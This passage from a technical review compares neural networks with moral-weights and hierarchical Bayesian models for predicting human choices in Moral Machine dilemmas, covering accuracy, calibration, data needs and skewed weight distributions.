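Hinge loss is better suited to identifying a single chosen item. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) uses a version of it to train networks that pick one object from a set, partly because it accounts for the chosen object's margin over the others. Researchers studying moral judgement usually want to know how divided people are, so cross-entropy is the better choice.

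### What a plain sum cannot represent

The invented unit that counts adults crossing illegally resembles an interaction in the Moral Machine data. Agrawal and colleagues look at a choice between an elderly woman and a girl, then at the same choice with a woman added to each side. In a plain sum the two added women cancel out, so the prediction can't change. When the car was heading for the girl's side and that side was crossing illegally, 66% of respondents saved the girl when she was alone, but 53% saved her when a woman was with her. When the girl's side was crossing legally, the figures were 89% and 87%. Respondents seem to have been more willing to excuse a child for crossing illegally when no adult was with her.

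A modeller can't easily add every such interaction to a weights model in advance, because the 42 inputs can form 11,480 groups of three, and some patterns involve many more than three inputs. With a network, the modeller doesn't have to list the interactions.

The network can also weight the same person differently depending on their side of the screen, because it has separate parameters for a girl on the left and a girl on the right. The weights model uses one weight for both. Separate parameters could improve predictions if respondents tended to click on the left-hand picture. But it's hard to see why a girl's life would matter more on one side, so most differences between the sides are probably noise or clicking habits.

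A network that takes both options together can even predict cyclic preferences. Suppose a third of people rank a girl above a doctor and a doctor above two elderly men. Another third rank the doctor first, the elderly men second and the girl last. The rest rank the elderly men first, the girl second and the doctor last. Two thirds of people would then save the girl over the doctor, two thirds the doctor over the elderly men, and two thirds the elderly men over the girl. Each person is consistent, but no single set of utilities fits the majorities, because the girl's utility would have to be higher than itself. A model based on utilities could still represent this population if it had separate weights for each person instead of one set for everybody.

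### Three levels of structure

Networks and weights models differ in how much structure the modeller imposes. In the table, x and y describe two options, and the formula gives the log-odds of choosing x over y. The functions f and g are neural networks, and w is a list of moral weights.

| Model | Log-odds of choosing x | Interactions it can learn | Can it predict cycles? | Does each option have its own value? |
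| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint network | f(x, y) | Within an option and between options | Yes | Not in general |
| Shared scorer | g(x) − g(y) | Within an option | No | Yes, but the value is hard to explain |
| Weights model | w·x − w·y | Only those the modeller adds | No | Yes, as a sum of moral weights |

Agrawal and colleagues use a joint network, which takes in both outcomes together. Wiedeman and colleagues also use a joint network, but add a step that rescales the numbers between layers. Goel and colleagues use a small transformer that also takes in both outcomes together.

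A shared scorer runs the same network on each option separately and subtracts one score from the other. Each option could have 22 inputs, made up of twenty character counts, the signal, and whether the car is heading for that group. With three hidden layers of 32 units, this scorer would have 2,880 parameters, not counting the output bias, which cancels in the subtraction. Removing the hidden layers would leave one parameter for each of the 22 inputs, and the scorer would become a weights model.

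The scorer therefore assigns a utility to every option, although nobody specified any moral weights. Suppose it scores saving the girl's group at 1.9 and saving the baby's group at 2.6. The difference of −0.7 gives a prediction that about 33% of people would save the girl's group. As in a weights model, only the differences between scores affect the predictions. A researcher could use such scores to rank every possible group. But the 1.9 comes from thousands of parameters, none of which is an entry for how much the girl contributes. Rescoring the group without her would give a difference, but it could change with her companions and the signal.

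A shared scorer can learn that adults lose more than children by crossing illegally, because that interaction is within one group. It can't represent every interaction between groups, but a joint network can. Suppose people take account of the signal when choosing between two men but ignore it when choosing between a man and a cat. To fit the choices between men, a shared scorer must score a man crossing legally higher than a man crossing illegally, say by 1. To make the signal irrelevant against a cat, it must then score a cat crossing illegally 1 higher than a cat crossing legally. It would therefore predict that people choosing between two cats prefer the one breaking the law.

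A difference of scores can fit the probabilities only if they satisfy a stricter condition than avoiding cycles. If people's choices come close to satisfying it, building this structure into the network can help. Wang, Mo and Zhao (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, tested a similar restriction using data on travel choices. Their restricted network calculated the utility of taking the bus from the features of the bus trip and the traveller, while the unrestricted one could also use the features of every other way to travel. With ten layers of about 600 units, the restricted network would have about 0.5 million parameters, compared with about 3 million for the unrestricted one.

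The restricted network predicted choices 2–3% more accurately on two datasets. Wang and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Approximation error is the error that remains when a model has the best parameters its structure allows. Estimation error comes from having too little data to find those parameters. Restricting a network can only increase the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error by more. The gain in accuracy may not carry over to moral dilemmas, where people might compare the two groups more directly than they compare a bus with a car.

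### Making the order of the options irrelevant

Swapping the two sides of a dilemma shouldn't change which group the model favours, but the structure of a joint network doesn't guarantee this. In Agrawal and colleagues' encoding, a swap means exchanging the two sets of character counts and reversing the inputs for the car's side and the signal. If the probability of saving the left group was 80% before the swap, it should be 20% afterwards, because the favoured group is now on the right.

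The simplest remedy is to run the network on both orders and average the results. Suppose it gives the girl's group an 80% chance when that group is on the left. When the groups are swapped, it gives the baby's group a 26% chance, which implies 74% for the girl's group. The average is 77%, whichever order comes first. Goel and colleagues average their predictions this way, partly because their trained network gave different results for the two orders. The method works with any network, but it doubles the computation and corrects the inconsistency only after training.

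Modellers can also build the symmetry into the network. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) does this by subtracting the result for one order from the result for the other:

F(x, y) = f(x, y) − f(y, x)

If f gives 2.0 for one order and 0.5 for the other, F is 1.5 and becomes −1.5 after a swap. Used as log-odds, these values give probabilities of 82% and 18%, which add up to 100%.

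Rigutini, Papini and colleagues (2023), in *SortNet*, achieve the symmetry by sharing parameters within the network. Every hidden unit is paired with another that has the parameters for the two options exchanged, so swapping the options swaps the roles of the paired units. They prove that, despite this restriction, a network with enough units can approximate essentially any function that has this symmetry and that an ordinary network of the same type could approximate.

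None of these methods rules out cycles. Rigutini and colleagues acknowledge this for their network, which they built to sort search results. A cycle could make the ranking depend on the starting order. When they shuffled the same items and sorted them again, the rankings were usually identical, and the rare differences involved one to five positions in a thousand. The network's training data contained a consistent order, from which it had mostly learned to avoid cycles. Moral choices pooled from many people might be less consistent.

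Scoring each option with the same network and subtracting the scores removes both problems. Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019) prove in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* that swapping the options then exactly reverses the result, and that the preferences cannot form a cycle. Their design generalises RankNet, an earlier network for ranking search results. *Pair2Score* (2026) uses the same approach to compare essays, running both through one language model and subtracting their scores. Its training loss, ln(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the preferred essay's score minus the other's, is the cross-entropy loss for a choice between two options.

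The subtraction must come last, because a bias added after it would favour whichever option came first. A modeller who suspected that respondents clicked more often on the left could still include a bias during training and remove it when predicting moral preferences.

### How data and calibration limit the network

A network with 3,521 parameters, trained on only a few hundred choices, can fit chance patterns that won't recur in new data. Agrawal and colleagues found that their network did poorly on small datasets and overtook the weights models only at around 100,000 choices, a number laboratory studies would rarely collect. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) attribute this kind of difficulty to noise in human choices, which ordinary networks need very large samples to overcome.

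Bourgin and colleagues propose training the network first on artificial choices generated by a psychological model, so that it starts from a plausible theory instead of random parameters. The same method could work for moral dilemmas. A researcher could fit a weights model to the real choices available, use it to generate a million artificial ones, and train a network on those before training it on the real ones. The network would begin the second stage with roughly the same predictions as the weights model and change them only where they didn't fit the real choices. It would also keep the weights model's mistakes wherever there were too few real choices to correct them.

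A network trained on enough data to rank dilemmas well can still be too confident. Cross-entropy rewards correct probabilities, but a flexible network can keep lowering its training loss by assigning higher probabilities to answers it has memorised. Agrawal and colleagues note that many modern networks are poorly calibrated despite a good AUC, so they compared their network's predictions with the share of people choosing each side. The line of best fit, weighted by each dilemma's number of answers, had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001, where perfect calibration would give 1 and 0.

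That is strong evidence that the predictions are correct on average. Individual predictions could still be wrong, and researchers can check them directly only for dilemmas with many responses.

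## Which approach predicts real choices better, and how much data does it need?

Given enough data, a direct network predicts Moral Machine choices slightly better than a weights model. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), using 12.5 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their follow-up paper, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020), repeated the comparison with 15.2 million choices.

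| Model | Accuracy, 2019 | AUC, 2019 | Accuracy, 2020 | AUC, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same weight for every character | 57.1% | 0.616 | – | – |
| One weight for humans, one for animals | 63.0% | 0.702 | – | – |
| Weights for swerving and illegal crossing only | – | – | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| A weight for each character | 73.2% | 0.780 | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Character weights plus swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% | 0.826 | 75.6% | 0.814 |
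| Direct network | 77.4% | 0.845 | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Table lookup (upper bound) | – | – | 80.4% | 0.890 |

A model that gives every character the same weight can only predict that people save the larger group, so it can't predict choices between groups of the same size. Separate weights for the twenty characters raise accuracy by 16 points in the 2019 study. Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally add another 3 to 4 points in both studies. The network improves on this 22-weight model by 1.1 points in 2019 and 1.2 in 2020, so the simpler model can predict most of what the network can.

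The network's lead is small but real. The 2020 test set held about 3 million choices, so chance would shift accuracy by only a few hundredths of a point. Memorisation is a more serious worry, because the 2019 paper doesn't specify whether the same dilemma could appear in both training and testing. In the 2020 study, every test dilemma was new to the models, and the network kept its lead, though its accuracy was 0.6 points lower than in 2019. The model with only character weights dropped by 1.3 points, and it has far too few weights to memorise individual dilemmas, so the network's drop probably reflects a different mix of choices.

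Adding simple interactions to the weights model doesn't close the gap with the neural network. Agrawal and colleagues tried a version with combinations of two and three features, 1,562 features in all, and repeatedly removed those whose weights could plausibly be zero. The final version had 181 features and an AUC of 0.819. Its accuracy was 75.8%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than that of the model with 22 weights.

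### How close do the models come to the ceiling?

The 2020 figures are enough to work out how much of the attainable improvement each model achieves, the measure that Fudenberg and colleagues propose. Flipping a coin gives 50%, and the table lookup gives 80.4%. The shares are then

Weights model: (75.6 − 50) / (80.4 − 50) = 84%

Direct network: (76.8 − 50) / (80.4 − 50) = 88%

With character weights alone, the share is 72%. The same calculation with AUC gives 81% for the full weights model and 85% for the network.

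These shares are probably too low, because 80.4% is a rough ceiling and likely too high. Agrawal and colleagues scored the lookup table on the same answers they had used to fill it, so the table would be less accurate on new answers to the same dilemmas.

The true ceiling can't be much below 76.8%, though, because the network reached that figure on choices it hadn't trained on. If the ceiling were exactly 76.8%, the weights model would have achieved 96% of the attainable improvement. On these figures, the weights model's share is between 84% and 96%.

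### Does one percentage point matter?

A model can be accurate on average and still make large errors on particular kinds of dilemma. In the 2019 study, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where the network predicted choices much better than the weights model. The table gives the share of people who saved the first character and the two models' predictions. The car is heading for the first character in the first four rows and for the man in the last.

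| Saved | Instead of | Observed | Weights model | Direct network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnant woman crossing illegally | Cat crossing legally | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| Man crossing illegally | Cat crossing legally | 69.2% | 30.8% | 73.4% |
| Elderly woman crossing illegally | Cat crossing legally | 67.0% | 30.6% | 62.2% |
| Boy crossing illegally | Elderly man crossing legally | 65.0% | 35.3% | 65.9% |
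| Boy, no signal | Man, no signal | 88.7% | 58.3% | 90.3% |

In a dilemma where saving a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally means swerving and killing a cat, the weights model predicts that most people would save the cat. The penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweigh the difference between the moral weights the model assigns to the woman and the cat. Most respondents evidently gave swerving and illegal crossing much less importance when the choice was between a person and an animal.

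On this dilemma, the weights model predicts 22% of people's choices correctly and the network predicts 78%, a difference of 56 points. If the weights model trailed the network by that much on 2% of choices and matched it on the rest, its overall accuracy would be 1.1 points lower, which is the entire gap in the 2019 study.

When choosing between the boy and the man, 88.7% of people save the boy. Both models predict that choice, so they have the same accuracy, but the weights model predicts a much more even split. Cross-entropy loss, unlike accuracy, reflects this error, averaging 0.58 per choice for the weights model and 0.35 for the network.

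These are some of the weights model's worst cases, so they make its large errors look more common than they are. Someone predicting a large batch of varied dilemmas would lose little accuracy by using it, but someone using it to learn what the public thinks about people and animals would sometimes get the majority view backwards. Adding features for six types of dilemma raised the model's accuracy to 77.1% in the 2019 study, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

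### Why information criteria stop penalising complexity

Researchers often choose between models with an information criterion, a score that combines how well a model fits with a penalty for complexity. The best known is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of values fitted to the data, and L is the probability the model gives to all the observed choices together. Lower AIC scores are better. Agrawal and colleagues report a normalised AIC, which can be read as a score per choice. For N choices, it equals 2k/N plus twice the average cross-entropy loss.

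In the 2020 study, the normalised AIC (lower is better) was 1.052 for the weights model and 0.999 for the network, a difference of 0.053 in the network's favour. AIC adds a penalty of 2 per parameter, and the network has 3,521 parameters against 22 weights, so its total penalty is 2 × 3,499 = 6,998 higher. Averaged over 15.2 million choices, the extra penalty is about 0.0005 per choice, roughly a hundredth of the network's advantage. With 10,000 choices, it would be 0.70 per choice, and the network would score much worse than the weights model. The extra penalty would cancel the advantage at around 130,000 choices, assuming the network fitted equally well with that much data.

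The Bayesian information criterion is stricter because it replaces the 2 in front of k with ln N, which is about 16.5 here. The extra penalty is still only 0.004 per choice. With this much data, both criteria favour the model that fits better, even if the improvement is trivial. Significance tests have a similar problem, because almost any difference is significant in a sample of millions.

Researchers can still use held-out data to detect overfitting at this scale. But a test on held-out data doesn't measure how readable a model is, so researchers have to decide whether an extra percentage point justifies replacing 22 weights with 3,521 parameters.

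### How many choices does a network need?

Agrawal and colleagues also trained the models on samples of different sizes. The weights models did well with about as many choices as a large laboratory experiment collects, and they improved little with more. The network did much worse at first but kept improving, and it passed them at around 100,000 choices, or about 7,700 complete sessions of thirteen dilemmas. For their own follow-up experiments, Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people for 28 dilemmas each, which is fewer than 60,000 answers.

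The network starts to predict better than the weights model when its estimation error, which shrinks with more data, falls below the weights model's approximation error, which more data doesn't reduce. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how badly a plain sum fits the choices. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated choices in another paper, subtitled *A Statistical Learning Theory Perspective*. They compared a logistic model with a network of five layers of 100 units, on samples of 100 to 1 million choices. Because they had generated the choices themselves, they knew the lowest possible error.

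In the first simulation, the choices followed a plain weighted sum. The logistic model did slightly better than the neural network, and both needed about 10,000 choices to come close to the lowest possible error. In the second, the true utilities included squared terms that the logistic model lacked. The logistic model stopped improving after about 1,000 choices, and the network beat it even on fairly small samples, although the network needed between 100,000 and 1 million choices to recover the true probabilities. The third simulation added interactions and hid some of the inputs from both models. Neither model could reach the lowest possible error, however much data it had, but the network came closer.

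In the first simulation, the network had about 2,000 times as many parameters as the logistic model but needed only slightly more data. Wang and colleagues argue that estimation error depends more on how large a network's parameters are than on how many there are. Modellers can keep the parameters small by penalising large values during training. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a dataset is big enough.

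Wang and colleagues then tested the same models on a survey of American travel. The logistic model predicted better with around 1,000 observations and the network with more than 10,000, and the network was still improving at 500,000. The network needed perhaps a tenth as much data to outperform the logistic model as it did on the Moral Machine, possibly because a plain sum fits moral dilemmas better than it fits travel, which would leave the network less room to improve on the dilemmas. Differences in the networks and their training could also contribute, so neither dataset gives a reliable threshold for a new one.

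Better inputs can reduce the amount of data a network needs. When Agrawal and colleagues added each dilemma's type, one of six, to their network's inputs, it did better on small datasets. On large ones the extra inputs made almost no difference, presumably because the network could already learn the types from the data.

### Pretrained networks and knowledge of the person

Another way to reduce the data requirement is to start with a network already trained on a wide variety of artificial tables. Given a new dataset, the network takes the known answers as part of its input and predicts the unknown ones without changing its parameters. *TabPFN* (2025), a statistical study of one such network, quotes the developers' claim that the network outperforms all earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 samples.

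Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, tested TabPFN against a hierarchical Bayesian model on 98 shoppers' choices among four brands of yogurt. They held out each shopper's last three purchases. TabPFN predicted 77.2% of these (227 of 294) and the hierarchical model 74.5% (219). TabPFN did better for shoppers with 11 to 40 recorded purchases, and worse for those with fewer or more. Its overall advantage is fragile, because five shoppers accounted for about 91% of its lead in log-likelihood. Still, the result suggests that a pretrained network can compete with a good weights model on far fewer than 100,000 choices.

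Knowing who was choosing mattered much more than the type of model. A logistic model with one set of weights for everyone predicted only 47.6% of the purchases, and TabPFN did about as badly when its inputs didn't distinguish between shoppers. People may well be more loyal to a yogurt brand than to a moral principle, so the effect could be smaller for moral dilemmas. But Agrawal and colleagues compared their network only with models that give everyone the same weights, so their results don't show how it would compare with Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model, which learns from each respondent's earlier answers. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses kidney-allocation data that allow closer study of individuals, because participants judged 60 scenarios a day over ten days.

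### Can results from different papers be ranked?

Networks had a much bigger lead in a more recent comparison, *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used almost the same 15.2 million choices as the 2020 study. Its network first learned to compress and reconstruct the descriptions of dilemmas, then to predict the choices. The network's accuracy was 78.9% and its AUC was 0.850, compared with 71.9% and 0.779 for a linear model.

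Much of the seven-point gap comes from a weak baseline. The linear model's figures are identical to those of the 2020 model that had only character weights. Zhang and colleagues included the crossing signal as an input, but they describe coding it as 0, 1 or 2, like the labels in the public file. Such labels don't suit a weighted sum, which may be why the signal seems to have added nothing. The network would lead the better weights model, which scored 75.6%, by about 3 points.

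Even that comparison is unreliable, because Zhang and colleagues used roughly 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing without specifying whether all the answers to a given dilemma went into the same set. If they didn't, the network could have memorised popular dilemmas. The 2020 split ruled this out.

The 78.9% result helps to locate the ceiling on accuracy, which applies even to a model trained on other people's answers to the same dilemmas. If that result holds up, the ceiling is between about 79% and 80.4%, and the weights model in the 2020 study achieved between 84% and 89% of the attainable improvement.

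Other studies differ too much to rank. Goel and colleagues report 77.1% for their transformer, but they used only choices from people who had filled in a survey, and they tested it on 1.7 million scenarios that apparently occurred just once. Such a test set would contain few age dilemmas, which recur constantly, and many number dilemmas, which rarely recur. They also don't report how well a weights model predicts the same choices. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses a reduced version of the data that removes some attributes and merges others, for instance by grouping all the humans as "person". Merging inputs can lower the highest accuracy that any model could reach.

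Some studies use measures other than accuracy. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on choices from 160 psychology experiments, tested it on tasks it hadn't trained on, including moral decisions, and scored it by log-likelihood. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* measures the distance between a model's nine average preferences and those of the public, but a model could match all nine averages and still mispredict people's choices in many individual dilemmas.

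Small differences between papers' results would be weak evidence that one model is better, even if every paper reported accuracy. The model with only character weights scored 1.3 points lower in Agrawal and colleagues' second study than in their first, which is more than the gap between their best weights model and their network in either study. Researchers need to test two models on the same held-out choices to find out which predicts better.

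## What happens when the weights are not distributed as assumed?

The hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that moral weights follow a normal distribution within a group. If many small influences add up to determine how much a person values youth, the central limit theorem makes this assumption reasonable. But the influences may not add up, and a group might include a small minority with very strong views. Wiedeman and colleagues used simulated respondents to test how much a wrong assumption matters, and whether a direct network, which doesn't assume any particular distribution, predicts better.

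### Six simulated populations

Wiedeman and colleagues started with a normally distributed population, whose 18 average weights and covariance matrix roughly matched the values that Kim and colleagues had inferred for Denmark. They then created five skewed populations by transforming each person's weights one at a time:

new weight = ξ + (α/κ)(1 − e^(−κz))

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the person's original weight and the mean. κ sets the skew, and α and ξ keep the mean and variance unchanged. (The formula is the standard form of the transformation. The paper prints ξ inside the bracket, which would shift the mean.) A positive κ produces a long tail of low weights, and a negative κ produces a long tail of high ones. Each weight has its own randomly generated κ, with an average size of about 0.5 in the least skewed population and 2.5 in the most skewed.

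Each population had 3,000 people, 1,000 of whom were used only for testing. Each person answered thirteen randomly generated dilemmas. Each outcome involved up to five characters, and in about three quarters of the dilemmas both outcomes involved the same number, so that numbers alone wouldn't decide most answers. In the main version, people chose each outcome with the probability given by the logistic function. In a deterministic version, they always chose the outcome with the higher utility.

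Wiedeman and colleagues compared four predictors. An oracle given each person's true weights sets the upper limit. Maximum likelihood finds the weights that best fit one person's eight answers, using no information about other people. The Bayesian model combines the same eight answers with a normal distribution, and is given the population's mean and covariance rather than estimating them.

The direct network has densely connected layers with a rescaling step between them, and uses cross-entropy loss. It was trained on eight answers each from samples of 25, 50, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 people, so the largest sample contained 16,000 answers. Its input represents both outcomes with 24 numbers. Kim and colleagues need 24 numbers for a single outcome, so the input probably contains the differences between the two. Using differences would lose nothing here, because the simulated people respond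 only to differences, but it could hide interactions in real choices.

| Predictor | Information about the group | Information about the person | Accuracy as skew increases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | None needed | Exact weights | Sets the upper limit |
| Bayesian model | Mean and covariance, assumed normal | Eight answers | Rises beyond the mildest skew |
| Maximum likelihood | None | Eight answers | Hardly changes |
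| Direct network | Other people's answers | None | Rises clearly |

The network outperformed the Bayesian model when the weights were skewed, even though it was given no information about the person whose choices it was predicting. The Bayesian model outperformed maximum likelihood in every population, so a normal prior was better than no prior even where it was wrong. Larger training samples generally improved the network, although a sample of 1,000 people sometimes gave slightly worse results than a smaller one, probably by chance.

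With deterministic choices, the oracle was always right and the differences between populations generally grew. Wiedeman and colleagues repeated the simulation with an abstract dilemma described by 16 numbers, each with its own weight, and a newly generated mean, covariance and κ values. The trends were the same, so they don't depend on the Moral Machine's characters.

### Why skew helps a network that treats everyone alike

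Suppose two options are equal except that one has an extra feature. For 80% of people the feature's weight is −1, and for the other 20% it is +5. The average weight is 0.2, and a model that applied this average to everyone would predict that 55% choose the option with the feature. But the majority choose it only 27% of the time and the minority 99% of the time, so the actual share is

0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 41%

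A network trained on enough answers would learn the 41% directly. A normal distribution with the correct mean and the correct standard deviation of 2.4 still predicts 53%. The minority's strong views pull the average weight above zero, but each person in the minority still makes only one choice.

The same example shows why a group-level prediction can be more accurate in a skewed population than in a normal one with the same mean and variance. The table gives the highest accuracy a model can reach by making the same prediction for everyone.

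| Population | Accuracy, random choices | Accuracy, deterministic choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, mean 0.2, standard deviation 2.4 | 53% | 53% |
| 80% at −1, 20% at +5 | 59% | 80% |

People divide almost evenly for and against the feature in the normal population, while most people are on the same side in the skewed one. Wiedeman and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance.

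Their transformation produces a more extreme version of this. If κ is 2, the formula simplifies to

new weight = mean + standard deviation × (7.39 − e^(−2z)) / 54.1

The 84% of people whose original weight was no more than one standard deviation below the mean end up between the mean and 0.14 standard deviations above it. About half of the variance comes from the most extreme one person in 30,000, and a sample of 3,000 will usually include nobody that extreme. In the most skewed population, κ for youth is −4.59. In a sample of 3,000 from that distribution, even the most unusual person would typically differ from the average by less than 1% of the nominal standard deviation.

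People in the most skewed samples are nearly unanimous about some features, so the same prediction works well for all of them. This agreement also makes the comparison less favourable to the Bayesian model than it looks. Wiedeman and colleagues give the model the exact mean and covariance and describe this as a best case. But with that covariance, the model assumes large differences between people, so it will tend to treat chance variation in eight answers as evidence of unusual values. Kim and colleagues' original model estimates the spread from the respondents it has. On these samples it would find a much smaller spread and rely more on the group average.

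The covariance is wrong in another way too. Transforming each weight separately preserves only the variances, although Wiedeman and colleagues write that their transformation preserves the covariance. If two weights start with a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 0.12 when both have a κ of 2, and to 0.02 when one κ is 2 and the other is −2. A Bayesian model that still assumes 0.5 will update its estimate of one weight using answers that contain almost no information about it. Someone would have to rerun the simulation with an estimated covariance to find out how much of the network's advantage remains.

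### Why eight answers did not personalise the network

Wiedeman and colleagues first tried to adapt the network to each person by briefly training it further on that person's eight answers. This had no significant effect on accuracy, so they dropped the step. They conclude that eight answers were too few.

Eight answers were enough to be useful to the Bayesian model, though, because it includes information about how people tend to differ. If youth matters much more to some people than to others, a surprising answer about a child mostly changes the estimated weight for youth. The network had trained on everyone's pooled answers, so it learned the average response to each dilemma but not which differences between people are common. Further training on eight answers adjusts thousands of shared parameters, and the adjustments needn't correspond to any plausible change in someone's values. Brief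 training barely changes the predictions, while longer training risks memorising the eight answers. There was also little to gain in the most skewed populations, where most people were close to typical.

Each person's own answers would matter far more if the population were divided instead of skewed. Suppose half of a group has a weight of +3 for some feature and half has −3. This distribution is far from normal, but on a dilemma that isolates the feature, a network that predicts the same choice for everyone can't do better than 50%. After seeing one answer to that dilemma, a Bayesian model with a normal prior centred on zero would put the person's estimated weight on the correct side of zero 95% of the time and predict their next choice on the same dilemma correctly 91% of the time. In the simulations, skew brought most people closer together, which benefits a group-level network. This doesn't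 support the broader conclusion that networks do better whenever weights aren't normal.

A network could also learn to use personal information if its training inputs included each person's earlier answers. The training data would then contain many examples of how people's first eight answers relate to their next five. Wiedeman and colleagues suggest combining a network with maximum likelihood, because the network draws on the group and maximum likelihood draws on the individual, but they didn't test the combination.

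### A wrong prior or a wrong utility?

Every simulated person added up 18 moral weights, as the Bayesian model assumes. Only the distribution of those weights across people differed from the model's assumptions. Wiedeman and colleagues conclude that the network has an advantage because researchers usually don't know how values are distributed or how people decide. Their simulations test only the claim about distribution, because the simulated people always decided by a weighted sum, even in the abstract version.

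By contrast, in the simulations by Wang and colleagues described earlier, everyone has the same weights, each either +1 or −1, but in two of the three scenarios the true utility contains terms that the logistic model omits.

| | Utility is a plain sum | Utility is not a plain sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Weights are distributed as assumed** | Wiedeman and colleagues' normal population, Wang and colleagues' first scenario | Wang and colleagues' other scenarios |
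| **Weights are distributed differently** | Wiedeman and colleagues' skewed populations | Tested by neither |

Real respondents could belong in the last cell, where both assumptions fail.

*Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) notes that in hierarchical models, the prior has less effect on a person's estimated weights as that person gives more answers. For example, someone from the minority might have a weight of +5, while the model assumes a normal prior with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2.4. If the person's answers alone give an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 3, the combined estimate is only 2.1. Sixteen times as many answers would raise it to 4.6. But no number of answers would correct the error from omitting an interaction, as Wang and colleagues found in their simulations.

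The distinction is easy to miss in real data because differences between people can look like a more complicated utility. In the 80–20 example, 41% of people choose the option with one extra feature. With five such features, the majority almost never choose it and the minority almost always do, so 21% choose it overall. A pooled model, which has one weight for everyone, needs a weight of −0.35 to fit the 41%, and it then predicts 15% for five features. A network could fit both figures and would beat the pooled model, even though each person simply adds up the weighted features.

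Agrawal and colleagues' network predicted real choices slightly better than pooled weights models did. Part of that lead may likewise come from differences between people rather than from interactions within each person's judgement. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the network with a model that keeps the pooled models' plain utility but lets the weights vary between people.

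### Would a more flexible prior close the gap?

A Bayesian model doesn't have to assume a normal distribution, and with a suitable prior, a few answers can be highly informative. If the prior were that 80% of people have a weight of −1 on a feature and 20% have +5, then after someone chose the option with the feature three times in a row, the model would give a 93% probability that they had the +5 weight. If the person's first choice were instead the option without the feature, that probability would fall from 20% to 0.2%.

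*MixDPO* (2026) cites a theorem of McFadden and Train that, under mild conditions, mixed logit (a logistic model whose weights vary between people) can approximate any random utility model if the distribution of weights is flexible enough. The theorem assumes that the modeller can choose the features as well as the distribution, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular list of features is adequate. It also doesn't show how to find the right distribution. One common approach is to mix several normal distributions, which can represent distinct groups of people, but the modeller then has to decide how many to include.

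Krueger, Vij and Rashidi (2018), in *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice*, sort people into clusters that share the same weights and infer the number of clusters from the data instead of fixing it in advance. They tested the model on simulated populations of 2,000 people who each made eight choices between trips, about as much data as Wiedeman and colleagues' largest training sample. One population was normal, one had a heavy tail, and the others had two or three peaks. In all four, the model recovered the range of the weights and the location of the peaks. The task was easier than a Moral Machine dilemma, because the trips had only three features and people chose the option with the highest systematic utility about 93% of the time.

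Krueger and colleagues then analysed 3,579 real route choices by 455 German motorists. They left out a tenth of the data at a time and measured how well each model predicted that tenth. The table converts their results to an approximate cross-entropy loss per choice, where lower is better.

| Model of how motorists differ | Loss on held-out data |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone has the same weights | 0.480 |
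| Normal distributions | 0.426 |
| Fourteen classes of motorist | 0.417 |
| Number of clusters learned from the data | 0.413 |

Letting motorists differ produced about 80% of the total improvement, and replacing the normal distributions produced the rest. That remainder may not be due entirely to the shape of the distribution, because the normal model also treated each motorist's weights as unrelated to one another, while the clusters could capture connections between them.

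The choice of distribution made a bigger difference to the estimates of what motorists value. Under the normal model, the tenth of motorists who most disliked congestion would pay at least €25 to avoid an hour of it, compared with €67 under the cluster model. The medians were much closer, at about €15 and €11. If moral weights behave similarly, a normal prior could predict most choices well and still badly understate how strongly a minority feels.

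Some evidence from moral choices suggests that the normal prior is too restrictive. Sivill's predictions for the German driving study improved with a half-Cauchy prior on the standard deviations, which let people differ more. Sivill also replaced the normal distributions of individual weights and group averages with Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails. Combining the changes gave the highest accuracy of these versions on a single split of the data, but the half-Cauchy prior alone gave the most consistent results across splits. These results show that allowing for more people with unusual weights can help, but they don't show whether moral weights are skewed, because the Student-t distribution is symmetric.

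Wiedeman and colleagues didn't include a Bayesian model with a flexible prior. Such a model could learn the shape of the skewed populations from the same 2,000 people as the network, then also use each test person's eight answers. It would have more information than the network and the right form of utility, because every simulated person added up weights, so it could plausibly match or beat the network. Simulated data offer some support for modelling distinct groups. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) partly recovered the hidden groups in an artificial population by using a mixture of eight sets of weights, though without any training on real choices. With 18 moral weights and only eight answers per person, a flexible prior might still need far more people than the 2,000 in Krueger and colleagues' three-feature simulation.

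## Can a network show what a weights model is missing?

On the Moral Machine data, a direct network predicts only about one percentage point more choices correctly than a good weights model, but their predictions differ sharply on some dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues use these differences to improve the weights model, in a method they call Scientific Regret Minimization. They train both models on the same choices, list the dilemmas on which the predictions differ most, and look for a property those dilemmas share. They add that property to the weights model as a new feature, refit the weights, and repeat until the two models predict about equally well. They use the network only to guide these changes, so the result is still a weights model.

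"Regret" means error the model could have avoided, unlike the error that comes from people disagreeing. If the network predicts how people split on a dilemma and the weights model doesn't, the scenario parameters must contain information that the weights model isn't using.

### Why not compare the weights model with the data?

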